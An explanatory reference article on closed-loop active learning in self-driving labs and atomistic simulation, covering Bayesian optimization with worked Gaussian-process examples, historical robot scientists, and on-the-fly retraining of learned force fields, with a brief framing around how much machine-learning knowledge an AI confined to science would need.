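# Closed-Loop Active Learning in Self-Driving Labs and Simulation Campaigns, and How Much Machine Learning Its Operator Must Know

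## What is a closed discovery loop?

In a closed discovery loop, a computer picks an experiment, a machine carries it out, and the computer uses the result to update a model, which then picks the next experiment. No person decides the individual steps. Chemists and materials scientists have used such loops to look for photocatalysts, thin films and drug candidates. Researchers who simulate matter atom by atom use them to decide which computationally demanding calculations are worth doing. A campaign is one complete run of a loop towards a stated goal. A self-driving lab is a laboratory in which robots carry out the experiments that the algorithm chooses.

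In a closed discovery loop, each new measurement refines a model, and the refined model recommends what to do next. *ChemOS* (Roch, Häse and colleagues, 2020) uses this feedback to distinguish closed loops from other automated work. Many laboratories have robots but no closed loop. In combinatorial chemistry, for instance, chemists design the whole batch of experiments before the first one starts.

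### Matching a colour

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built about as simple a loop as a real laboratory can have. A robot mixes water with red, yellow and blue solutions of grocery-store food colouring. The goal is a mixture whose absorbance (how strongly it blocks light of a given wavelength) matches that of a target liquid. Written out, the problem is

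$$\min_{x}\ \lVert S(x)-y\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4=250,\quad x_i\ge 0$$

where $x$ holds the four volumes in microlitres, $y$ holds the target's absorbance at three wavelengths, and $S(x)$ is what the instrument reads for mixture $x$. The computer has no formula for $S$. The only way to get a value is to mix the liquids and measure them, which takes about four and a half minutes. Counting in whole microlitres there are some 2.7 million possible mixtures, so trying them all would take almost 23 years. Each campaign had 48 tries and lasted about four hours.

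In one turn of the loop, the computer proposes three dye volumes, and water makes up the rest. The robot takes a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the liquids into an empty well and mixes them by drawing them up and pushing them out again. A plate reader measures the absorbance. The computer adds the reading to its data and refits its model to the full set. It then searches the model for the mixture most worth trying next, and the next turn begins.

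The model in the middle of the loop is a surrogate, a statistical stand-in for $S$ that is quick to compute and predicts the absorbance of mixtures nobody has made. Qin and colleagues used three Gaussian processes, one per wavelength. A Gaussian process gives a standard deviation along with each prediction, and a formula called an acquisition function combines the two into a score for every candidate. A surrogate is useless without data, so the first 12 mixtures of each campaign were random and the loop began with the thirteenth.

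Active learning uses a model's current state, usually its uncertainty, to decide which data to collect next. In its pure form, the aim is a good model, so the computer samples where the model's predictions are most uncertain. The dye campaigns used a related method, Bayesian optimization, which also considers how good each candidate looks. Their aim was to find one good mixture, so mapping all the bad ones accurately would have wasted effort.

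The optimizer matched two of the three targets to within the plate reader's stated error, after 21 and 34 mixtures. On the other target, it settled into a narrow region where almost every well came out red, and its best error stayed roughly five times larger than in the first campaign. The robot still ran all 48 rounds.

The part of the loop that chooses the next experiment can be replaced. In three further campaigns, Qin and colleagues used an agent, a large language model (here Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) that works in steps, calling tools or writing and running code. The agent received the data as variables x and y, with no hint that they stood for dyes. It started with equal parts of everything, tried each liquid pure, and then wrote Python code to fit curves to the results. It matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Comparing these counts with the Bayesian optimizer's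 slightly favors the agent, because on two targets it finished before the optimizer was due to make its first non-random choice. Each method also had only one campaign per target.

### A supercomputer in place of the robot

The cycle requires a question that takes substantial resources to answer and a trusted way to answer it, but it doesn't require a robot. In atomistic simulation, the answers come from calculations run on a supercomputer.

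Suppose a researcher wants to watch lithium ions move through a solid. The simulation advances in tiny time steps, often millions of them, and needs the force on every atom at each step. A reference calculation can supply those forces. This is a quantum-mechanical computation, usually density functional theory (DFT), which derives the energy of a group of atoms from the distribution of their electrons. The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so running it at every step of a long simulation of thousands of atoms is infeasible. The researcher therefore uses an interatomic potential, a function that takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them. A potential that a computer has fitted to reference calculations has the same role here as the Gaussian processes in the dye laboratory.

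| Step | Dye laboratory | Simulation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Computer picks a mixture | Computer picks an arrangement of atoms, often one the simulation has just reached |
| Carry out | Robot mixes the liquids | Supercomputer runs a reference calculation |
| Measure | Plate reader gives three absorbances | Calculation gives energy and forces |
| Refit | Computer updates the surrogate | Computer updates the interatomic potential |
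| Choose again | Acquisition function scores new mixtures | Uncertainty of the potential shows where it needs more data |

Despite their similarity, the two loops differ in one way that affects what an operator has to know. In the dye laboratory, the surrogate only helps choose what to mix. If it predicts badly, the robot mixes the wrong liquid, the plate reader reveals the error, and one well is wasted. In a simulation, the potential usually stays in use after the loop ends and produces the scientific results directly. Most of the arrangements that the atoms pass through never get a reference calculation, so a bad potential can produce wrong physics without any measurement to reveal the error.

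### Loops without machine learning

Closed loops are older than the statistical models that now run most of them. Analytical chemists had them working in the 1970s, when computers became cheap enough to connect to an instrument. In 1974, Cram and Leitner described a computer that controlled the temperature and flow of a gas chromatograph, a device for separating mixtures, and optimized the separation in real time. In *Computer-assisted optimization in analytical chemistry*, Parker (1978) used the sequential simplex algorithm to tune a gas chromatograph and a colour test for calcium.

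With two settings to adjust, the simplex method starts from three experiments, which form a triangle on a chart of the settings. It drops the worst of the three, reflects that point through the midpoint of the other two, and runs the experiment at the new corner. Repeating this moves the triangle towards better results. The method needs only a ranking of the last few experiments. It doesn't predict results or estimate uncertainty, and the closest thing it has to a model is the triangle. Parker used regression separately to understand how the settings affected the result.

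More elaborate systems followed. In their review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) describe two from the 1980s that they would already count as self-driving labs. One, from 1982, adjusted its own solvents to separate organic compounds. The other, from 1988, used a robotic arm to raise the yield of reactions between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules.

The Robot Scientist project instead put scientific reasoning into the loop. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) set their system to work out which yeast gene does what in the pathway that makes aromatic amino acids. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight strains of yeast, each missing one gene, and nine chemicals to feed them singly or in pairs. That allowed 360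 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days, but the robot was limited to five rounds.

The model was a logic program listing the pathway's genes, enzymes and chemicals. A hypothesis had the form "this gene makes the enzyme for that step". The program used it to deduce whether the strain lacking the gene would grow on a given feed. A chemical from after the blocked step should restore growth, while one from before it should not. If the yeast did the opposite, the program rejected the hypothesis. The program also used active learning to choose its experiments. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* (Whelan and King, 2008) describes this as picking the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses. The program also tried to minimize expected cost, because the most expensive chemical cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest. King and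 colleagues found that this strategy was 3 times cheaper than always running the cheapest experiment and 100 times cheaper than choosing at random.

That robot was only semi-automated. Its successor, Adam, ran whole cycles without intellectual help, though its makers advised having a technician nearby. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Adam looked for enzymes that yeast was thought to have but whose genes were missing from its database, and it tested 20 hypotheses about 13 of them. Its experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses, none of which had earlier evidence. *Automating the practice of science* (2025) calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge.

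Adam shows that a closed loop can choose its experiments without a trained statistical model, though it used such models to interpret the results. It found candidate genes by searching for similar genes in other organisms, because pure logic was too slow for a metabolic model of that size, and it chose experiments by deduction over the metabolic model. But a yeast strain missing one of these genes grows only slightly differently from normal yeast. To judge whether a difference was real, Adam used decision trees and forests, which are classifiers trained on data, according to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*. The simplex is a better example of a loop with no trained model anywhere in the cycle.

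Using logic also required somebody to write the model down, which was possible because biochemists had studied yeast for decades. Adam could not reason about anything the model left out. It concluded that a gene called BCY1 makes the enzyme glutaminase, and the results from all 11 chemicals it tried supported this. But BCY1 was already known to help regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth Adam saw, and Adam's model did not include regulation. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, attributed the mistake to this gap.

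A statistical surrogate needs much less, only a list of adjustable settings and a number to improve, and it can start with no knowledge of the chemistry. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces today's self-driving labs to Adam's successor Eve, a drug-screening robot built around machine learning and active learning. King led both projects, so he is describing the influence of his own work. Bayesian optimization is now the most widely adopted way of choosing experiments in these labs, according to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). In *Embodied Science Agents*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to remove dye from wastewater, with over 200 million possible combinations of conditions. In 15 rounds, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, which corresponds to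 98.5% less dye left in the water.

### Four levels of machine learning knowledge

The move from logic to statistics made machine learning central to the loop. This matters for AI safety because some proposals would confine an AI to science and withhold knowledge of machine learning from it, since that knowledge could help it build or improve AI systems.

Whether such an AI could still run a discovery loop depends on what "knowledge of machine learning" covers. It can range from knowing how to press a button that fits a curve to knowing how to invent a new kind of model. The four levels below are this reference's own division, with examples from the dye campaigns.

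- *Running a fit* means calling existing software on the data and using what comes back. The operator passes the wells measured so far to an optimization library and sends the mixture it returns to the robot.
- *Configuring a fit* means choosing the model and its hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it fits data. Qin and colleagues chose a separate Gaussian process for each wavelength and an opening of 12 random mixtures, and kept the library's default rule for how similar two mixtures are.
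- *Diagnosing a bad fit* means noticing that the model is wrong, working out why, and changing the right thing. On the third target the agent's straight-line model missed because one of the absorbances levelled off instead of rising steadily with the amount of dye. The agent tried smaller amounts and switched to curves that flatten out.
- *Designing a new learning method* means inventing a model or a selection rule that no library yet contains. The acquisition function in the Bayesian campaigns began this way: Sebastian Ament and colleagues published it in 2023 to repair an older formula whose values often shrink to numerical zero, which leaves the computer with nothing to compare.

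The boundaries between these tasks are not sharp. Choosing a flattening curve at the start, because dyes are known to behave that way, is configuring, but switching to the same curve after seeing the straight line fail is diagnosing, which requires the operator to recognize the failure.

It also matters who supplies the knowledge and when. In the Bayesian dye campaigns, people configured everything beforehand, and from then on the software only ran fits. "Without human intervention" was therefore true only of the four hours at the robot. Nobody diagnosed problems while a campaign was running, so the optimizer could keep making red mixtures until the 48 rounds ended.

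## How does a Bayesian optimizer pick the next experiment?

The optimizer in the dye campaigns chose each mixture by calculating a prediction and a score. Both formulas are short enough to work through by hand for a small case. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, considers the method best suited to problems with fewer than about 20 adjustable settings, where time or money limits the campaign to a few hundred experiments.

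### Predicting an untested experiment

A Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. The kernel is the formula that turns the distance between two experiments into a number for how closely their results should agree. For one adjustable setting, the squared-exponential kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)},\qquad d=|x-x'|$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two values of the setting, such as two temperatures, and $d$ is the distance between them. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is how much results vary overall. The length-scale $\ell$ is how far the setting has to move before the results stop resembling each other. The kernel falls to 61% of its maximum for two experiments one length-scale apart, and to about 1% at three length-scales.

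Once a laboratory has results from $n$ experiments, the Gaussian process gives a predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for any other setting $x$:

$$\mu(x)=m+\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ lists the $n$ measured results. The prior mean $m$ is the result the user expects before seeing any data, and the formula subtracts it from every entry of $\mathbf{y}$. $\mathbf{K}$ is an $n$-by-$n$ table of kernel values between every pair of tested experiments, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each tested experiment. The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ describes how much repeated measurements of the same experiment would scatter. $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on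 the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the noise term changes only the kernel value between each experiment and itself. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the exponent $-1$ means matrix inversion.

Every measured result affects the predicted mean, and results from similar settings usually affect it more. The matrix inversion keeps two nearly identical experiments from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. Far from all the data, the entries of $\mathbf{k}_*$ shrink to zero, so the predicted mean returns to $m$ and the standard deviation to $\sigma_f$.

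The formula for the variance does not include the measured results, so as long as the hyperparameters stay fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which experiments the laboratory has run. A surprising result changes it by the same amount as an expected one.

If the model assumes measurements have no noise, its predicted curve passes exactly through every measurement with zero uncertainty there, so repeating an experiment would add no information. If the model assumes some noise, a little uncertainty remains at tested settings, and repeating an experiment can be worthwhile.

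### Scoring the candidates

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Frazier derives it by imagining an experimenter with one experiment left, who must then hand over the best thing actually tested. If the new result beats the best so far, $y_{\text{best}}$, the gain is the difference. If it doesn't, the gain is zero, because the experimenter keeps the old best. Nobody knows the gain in advance, but the Gaussian process supplies a probability for every possible result, and averaging the gain over them gives

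$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\left(\mu(x)-y_{\text{best}}\right)\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The score rises with both the predicted value and the uncertainty.

Upper confidence bound is a simpler rule:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

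A Bayesian optimizer scores each candidate by an optimistic estimate of its result, and the user sets the degree of optimism with $\kappa$. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes a campaign that used this rule to grow carbon nanotubes. The campaign varied four settings and found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

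Expected improvement looks only one experiment ahead. Planning the whole remaining budget would be better in principle, but the computation quickly becomes infeasible. Looking only one step ahead may not lose much, though. Frazier cites a special class of problems in which researchers could compute the best possible plan, and a one-step rule came within 98% of it.

### Two results, worked by hand

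Suppose a chemist can adjust one setting, $x$, and wants the highest possible $y$. Two experiments have given $y=0$ at $x=0$ and $y=1$ at $x=2$. Take a prior mean of 0, a signal variance of 1, a length-scale of 1 and no noise. The kernel between the two tested settings is $e^{-2}=0.135$, so

$$\mathbf{K}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.135\\0.135&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.138\\1.019\end{pmatrix}$$

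The prediction for any setting is then

$$\mu(x)=-0.138\,k(x,0)+1.019\,k(x,2)$$

The setting $x=1$ is one length-scale from both experiments, so both kernel values are 0.607 and the mean is 0.53. The variance formula subtracts 0.648 from 1, which leaves 0.352, a standard deviation of 0.59. The best result so far is 1, so $z=(0.534-1)/0.593=-0.785$. This gives $\Phi(z)=0.216$ and $\varphi(z)=0.293$, and the expected improvement is

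$$-0.466\times0.216+0.593\times0.293=0.07$$

The same steps give the other rows of this table. The candidate $x=10$ is so far from both experiments that they barely affect its prediction.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | UCB, $\kappa=2$ | UCB, $\kappa=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 1.72 | 2.91 |
| $x=3$ | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 2.20 | 3.78 |
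| $x=10$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Expected improvement selects $x=3$, which is next to the good result and far from the bad one. The model's prediction is also more uncertain there than at $x=1$, which has a measurement on either side. $x=1$ scores slightly worse than $x=10$, where the model has no information. Upper confidence bound also selects $x=3$ when $\kappa$ is 2, but it selects $x=10$ when $\kappa$ is 4.

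The prior mean matters about as much. If the chemist raises it from 0 to 1, untested regions look as good as the best result so far. The expected improvement becomes 0.40 at $x=10$ and 0.35 at $x=3$, so the next experiment moves to $x=10$. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign that drew a new prior mean at random in each round, between the worst and best results so far, to keep the search from getting stuck near an early success. The campaign produced high-quality strontium titanate films after 44 growth runs.

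### Changing the length-scale

If we keep the two measurements but set the length-scale to 3, the model assumes that results change slowly, so it extrapolates the rise from 0 to 1. At $x=3$ the mean increases from 0.62 to 1.28 and the standard deviation falls from 0.79 to 0.20. The probability that $x=3$ beats the current best goes from 31% to 92%, although we have added no data. If $y$ actually peaks at $x=2$, the model is wrong despite its high confidence.

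Software usually sets the length-scale by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the data already collected. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, write its logarithm as

$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=-\tfrac12(\mathbf{y}-m)^{\top}\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m)-\tfrac12\log\det\mathbf{C}-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

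where $\mathbf{C}$ stands for $\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}$ and $\det$ is the determinant. The first term penalizes hyperparameters that make the measured results look unlikely. The second penalizes models so flexible that they could have accommodated almost any results. The last is a constant. An optimization routine tries different hyperparameters until the total stops rising, and the loop typically repeats this after each new result.

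For the two measurements above, the total is −2.34 with a length-scale of 1 and −2.72 with a length-scale of 3, so the data are about 1.5 times as probable under the shorter one, which is weak evidence for it. The total is highest, though only slightly, as the length-scale shrinks to zero. At zero, every experiment is unrelated to every other, so all untested settings get the same score of 0.08 and the optimizer has no basis for choosing between them.

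Two measurements are too few to fix a length-scale. Frazier gives two remedies. One is to put a prior on the hyperparameters, so that the fit favours reasonable values unless the data strongly contradict them. The other is to average the predictions over many plausible hyperparameter values. Both require the user or the library's author to have decided what is reasonable. It also helps to collect a dozen or so results before the first fit, as the dye laboratory did with its random mixtures.

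When there are several settings, each usually gets its own length-scale, and a short fitted length-scale suggests the result is sensitive to that setting. The settings have to be put on comparable scales first. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give the example of a reactor pressure of 100,000 to 1,000,000 pascals and a mole fraction between 0.1 and 0.2. If a program measures distance on the raw numbers with one shared length-scale, pressure determines almost all of the distance.

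### Several goals at once

A catalyst may need both activity and stability, and improving one often harms the other. The simplest approach is to optimize a weighted sum of the two scores, which works if the chemist knows the weights in advance.

Maximizing a weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose material A scores 3 for activity and 1 for stability, material B scores 1 and 3, and material C scores 1.8 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, C gets a sum of 1.8, while the better of A and B gets at least 2. The search will therefore never rank C first, even though some users would prefer it.

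The alternative is to look for the whole Pareto front, the set of materials that no other material beats on one goal without losing on another. A, B and C are all on it. The optimizer measures progress by the hypervolume, which here is the total area covered by the rectangles between each material and a reference point of zero on both scores. A and B together cover 5 units, and adding C raises the total to 5.64. The acquisition function, expected hypervolume improvement, scores each candidate by how much area it should add on average, given the predictions and uncertainties for both goals.

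*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory called Ada used this rule to make palladium films that conduct well but need little heat to produce. In a simulation built from Ada's data, 100 steps covered as much hypervolume as 10,000 random samples.

The chemist still has to choose the reference point and the scale of each goal, and both affect which compromises the search favours.

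### Several experiments at once

Many robots can run a whole plate of samples in parallel. Filling the plate with the top-ranked candidates works poorly because they tend to be similar and give nearly the same information.

One fix, which Frazier calls the Constant Liar approximation, is to choose the batch one candidate at a time and assume a result for each, usually its predicted mean, before choosing the next. In the worked example, the first pick is $x=3$. The program adds an assumed result of 0.62 and recalculates. The uncertainty at $x=3$ drops to zero, and the score of $x=1$ falls to 0.06 because the assumed result also reduces the uncertainty there. The second robot therefore tests $x=10$, which still scores 0.08.

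Another method, Thompson sampling, draws a random curve from all the curves that fit the data, selects the highest point on it, and repeats this for each experiment in the batch. One laboratory used a version of it to propose 48 battery electrolytes at a time, according to Wakabayashi and Otsuka. If experiments finish at different times, the optimizer must also account for those still running, or it may assign the next free robot a nearly identical experiment.

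### Failures and forbidden conditions

Some conditions are impossible or dangerous, and the program should exclude them. Others may cause a film to peel off or a device to short-circuit, but nobody knows exactly where in the search space these failures begin.

For these, the optimizer can fit a second model that predicts the probability of a usable result, and multiply that probability by the expected improvement. Suppose $x=3$ in the worked example had only a 30% chance of working and $x=1$ had 90%. Their scores would become 0.05 and 0.07, and the optimizer would try $x=1$ first. When a failure would be dangerous or would damage the equipment, a strict cut-off is safer than this trade-off.

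If the program discards a failed experiment, the gap in the data may lead the optimizer to propose nearly the same failure again. Wakabayashi and colleagues instead assigned each failed growth run the worst valid result so far. Using this rule, they took 35 runs to grow tensile-strained films of strontium ruthenate, a magnetic oxide, with the best electrical transport reported for such films.

The rule makes sense when the synthesis failed but not when the instrument failed, because a broken detector is no evidence that the material is bad. Someone who knows the laboratory has to tell the program which kind of failure occurred, but they don't need to understand Gaussian processes to do so.

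### Solvents and molecules

A kernel uses distances between inputs, but there is no obvious distance between methanol and water. One-hot encoding gives each solvent its own column, with a 1 for the solvent in use and 0 for the rest, so every pair of solvents is equally far apart. Methanol and ethanol often behave alike, but under this encoding a result with methanol is no more informative about ethanol than about water.

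Chemists can do better by describing each solvent or molecule with measured or calculated properties. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) used up to 10 such properties for each categorical choice. Where none were available, it used a kernel based on the number of choices that differ between two recipes.

*Bayesian Optimization in Chemical Compound Sub-Spaces using Low-Dimensional Molecular Descriptors* (2026) also had the program build the kernel. The program added and multiplied simple kernels, and chose among the combinations with a criterion that rewards a good fit but penalizes extra parameters.

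A model can also learn the distances from the results. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a design problem in which a model mapped anti-reflection coatings, placing those with similar effects close together. The map roughly reproduced the order of the coatings' refractive indices, which nobody had given the model.

### Building in physical knowledge

Physical knowledge can enter through most parts of the method. Wakabayashi and Otsuka review several cases, including one of Wakabayashi's own.

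In a search for nickel-titanium alloys that change shape at high temperature, researchers built knowledge of diffusion into the kernel. The relevant changes during heat treatment depend on diffusion, so they measured distance in the square root of time and the inverse of temperature instead of the raw settings. Averaged over 50 runs, the search came close to the theoretical maximum within about 15 iterations, while the ordinary version had not reached it after 30.

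A group growing semiconductor films used the prior mean to encode their assumption that composition rises linearly with gas flow, so the Gaussian process had to learn only the deviations from that line. Their first six films all emitted light at wavelengths shorter than the target of 1,170 to 1,190 nanometres. The first film the optimizer proposed emitted at 1,175 nanometres. An ordinary Gaussian process would have had difficulty predicting how to reach the target, because its predictions return to a constant outside the range of its data.

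For lanthanum aluminate films, Wakabayashi and colleagues multiplied the acquisition function, expected improvement, by a weight that favoured recipes with equal amounts of lanthanum and aluminium. This search needed 15 growth runs to reach a good film, while the unweighted one needed 43 for a comparable result. The best recipe lay slightly outside the favoured range, and the search found it only because they had reduced the weight there without setting it to zero.

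Adding prior knowledge to the model can help or hurt the search. In one search for magnetic alloys with a high Curie temperature (the temperature above which a magnet loses its magnetism), pretraining the model on magnetic moments sped up the early search, but pretraining it on spin polarization, another magnetic property, made the search worse. This would have been hard for a person to predict, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend comparing any model with such added knowledge to a plain one.

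### What someone has to decide

Once the settings are in place, a program does the rest with fixed algebra. It fills in the kernel table, inverts it, maximizes the likelihood and ranks the candidates. In scikit-learn, a Python library, one command fits the model and another returns the means and standard deviations. An operator can run these commands without knowing what a matrix inverse is. Running a fit is the lowest of the four levels of machine learning knowledge.

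The decisions come before the campaign:

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and ranges | Which settings might matter, and how far each can safely go | Chemistry |
| Objective | Which measured number stands for success | Chemistry |
| Constraints and failures | Which recipes are impossible, and what a missing result means | Chemistry and instruments |
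| Representation | Which numbers describe a solvent or molecule | Both |
| Kernel and prior mean | How smoothly results change, and what to expect where there is no data | Machine learning, informed by chemistry |
| Noise model | How much repeated measurements scatter, and whether the scatter varies with conditions | Measurement, then machine learning |
| Hyperparameter fitting | Whether to maximize the likelihood, add a prior or average | Machine learning |
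| Acquisition function and batch rule | How much to explore, and how to spread parallel experiments | Mostly machine learning |
| Stopping rule | What result is good enough, and whether more experiments are likely to help | Chemistry for the target, machine learning for the forecast |

According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, the objective sometimes matters more than the choice of algorithm, because the optimizer can only improve the number it receives. A chemist who wants a particular film thickness might define the objective as minus the distance from the target. That number can never exceed zero, but a standard Gaussian process gives some probability to values above zero. The dye laboratory avoided this problem because its surrogates predicted the absorbances themselves, which can fall on either side of the target. Besides the chemistry needed to choose a target, the operator needs enough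 machine learning to notice when the objective's formula conflicts with the model.

Deciding when to stop also depends partly on chemistry. The dye campaigns stopped after a fixed number of mixtures, which required no judgement during the run. Other laboratories stop when a result is good enough or when progress stalls. A stall is harder to interpret, because the optimizer may have found the best recipe or may be stuck.

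Software can fill in most of the machine learning rows by itself. Yu and colleagues describe HEBO, a library that builds a kernel suited to mixed numerical and categorical settings and fits the kernel's hyperparameters. They find HEBO's defaults suitable for most uses. *BOOST* (2025) automates the choice of kernel and acquisition function together. Developers keep improving such defaults, and some offer whole optimizers as services.

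The user still has to describe the problem correctly. For *Honegumi*, Baird, Falkowski and Sparks (2025) built a website that asks the user to pick options from a grid, such as one objective or several, and then writes a working program. The grid has 4,096 possible combinations. The team tests that the programs run, but this doesn't check whether a user has picked the right one. They added tutorials because Bayesian optimization can fail when misapplied, and because new users can't easily see the assumptions in existing libraries.

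One of these assumptions is that results vary equally smoothly everywhere, because standard kernels depend only on the distance between two experiments, not on where they are. Materials often violate this assumption. Vanadium oxide films, for example, can change sharply with the amount of oxygen during growth. Near such a boundary, a standard Gaussian process may smooth over the jump and underestimate the uncertainty. Spotting this problem takes knowledge of both the material and the kernel, and a materials scientist would probably have only the first and a machine learning specialist only the second. Remedies include stretching the scale of the oxygen setting around the boundary and fitting a separate model on each side. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, researchers have so far made little use of them in experimental work on materials.

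## How does a simulation retrain its own force field as it runs?

The dye robot needed one recommendation every few minutes, but a molecular dynamics simulation, which follows atoms as they move, needs new forces at every step. The program uses Newton's laws to turn the forces into accelerations and shifts each atom slightly, which changes the forces. A step usually covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), because much longer steps would miss the atoms' vibrations, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps.

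DFT is too slow to calculate the forces at every step of a long simulation. In *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (2019), Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues simulated 31 aluminium atoms around one empty site. Each DFT calculation took over a minute on a 32-core machine, so a million of them would have taken about two years.

A learned interatomic potential, also called a force field, can approximate DFT energies and forces with much less computation. Most of these potentials treat the total energy as a sum of contributions from each atom, each depending only on the neighbours within a cutoff distance, often 5 to 8 ångströms. The forces are calculated from how the energy changes as the atoms move. Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, found that such potentials ran 2,000 to 5,000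 times faster than DFT for the materials they tested.

A force field becomes unreliable when the atoms reach an arrangement unlike its training data. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, trained a force field on crystalline lithium at 300 K. On similar crystals, its force error was 0.016 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), about 5% of the forces. On liquid lithium at 900 K, the error was 12.1 eV/Å, more than ten times the forces themselves.

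A low average error doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate this with a single particle whose true energy is $x^2+x^3e^{-x^2/2}$, which they approximate by $\theta_1x^2+\theta_2x^3$. Fitting the places where the particle spends most of its time gives $0.93x^2+0.21x^3$, with an average error of 0.25. But this curve peaks near $x=-3$ and keeps falling as $x$ decreases further, so the particle eventually escapes for good. Fitting only the two extremes, $x=-4$ and $x=4$, nearly doubles the average error to 0.46, but the particle doesn't escape.

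Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*, trained a potential on ten snapshots of solid aluminium. Its average force error was 13.5%, yet their uncertainty test stopped the simulation almost immediately. After 58 rounds of retraining, which added 225 snapshots, the simulation completed all 10,000 steps, although the average error had fallen only to 12%.

### Pause, calculate, refit, resume

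On-the-fly learning puts the retraining inside the simulation. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the energy and forces for the current arrangement of atoms.
2. It estimates how uncertain those predictions are.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, it moves the atoms and returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise it pauses the simulation and runs DFT on the current arrangement.
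5. It adds the DFT result to the training data and refits the potential.
6. It moves the atoms using reliable forces and returns to step 1.

Real programs take some shortcuts. The version Jinnouchi and colleagues built into VASP, a widely used DFT program, usually waits for about five new DFT results before refitting, unless the uncertainty reaches twice the threshold. It also skips the uncertainty test for ten steps after each DFT calculation, because consecutive arrangements are nearly identical and a second calculation would add little.

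DFT calls cluster at the start of a run and whenever the atoms move into new arrangements. Podryabinkin and Shapeev trained a lithium potential at 450 K and then restarted the simulation at 900 K, well above the melting point. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the new DFT calls came in the next 100. After that, the program rarely needed DFT. It had no information about the temperature change and called DFT based only on the positions of the atoms.

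The total energy of an isolated system should stay constant, but refitting the force field in the middle of a run changes the energy that the program assigns to the same arrangement of atoms. Novikov and colleagues avoid this by stopping the simulation, refitting, and restarting from the beginning, so the final run uses one force field throughout.

The alternative is to choose batches from a pool. The program runs many simulations with a fixed potential, saves the arrangements they pass through, and afterwards picks a set for DFT. It can compare candidates, drop near-duplicates, much as a laboratory does when it fills a plate with different samples, and run the DFT calculations in parallel. But nothing corrects the potential during the exploration, so some of the saved arrangements may be physically absurd. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026),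 a review of more than seventy studies, notes that some programs combine the two approaches by checking uncertainty during the run and choosing a batch at the end. The same choice arises whether researchers train a potential from scratch or adjust a pretrained one.

The method depends on step 2, in which the program must estimate its error without knowing the right answer, because computing that answer is the calculation the method is meant to avoid.

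### Bayesian error estimates

FLARE, a program by Vandermause and colleagues, predicts the force on each atom with a Gaussian process whose kernel compares the distances within pairs and triplets of atoms. The variance formula is the same as in Bayesian optimization, so the uncertainty grows as an atom's surroundings become less like those in the training set. Vandermause and colleagues call this the epistemic uncertainty.

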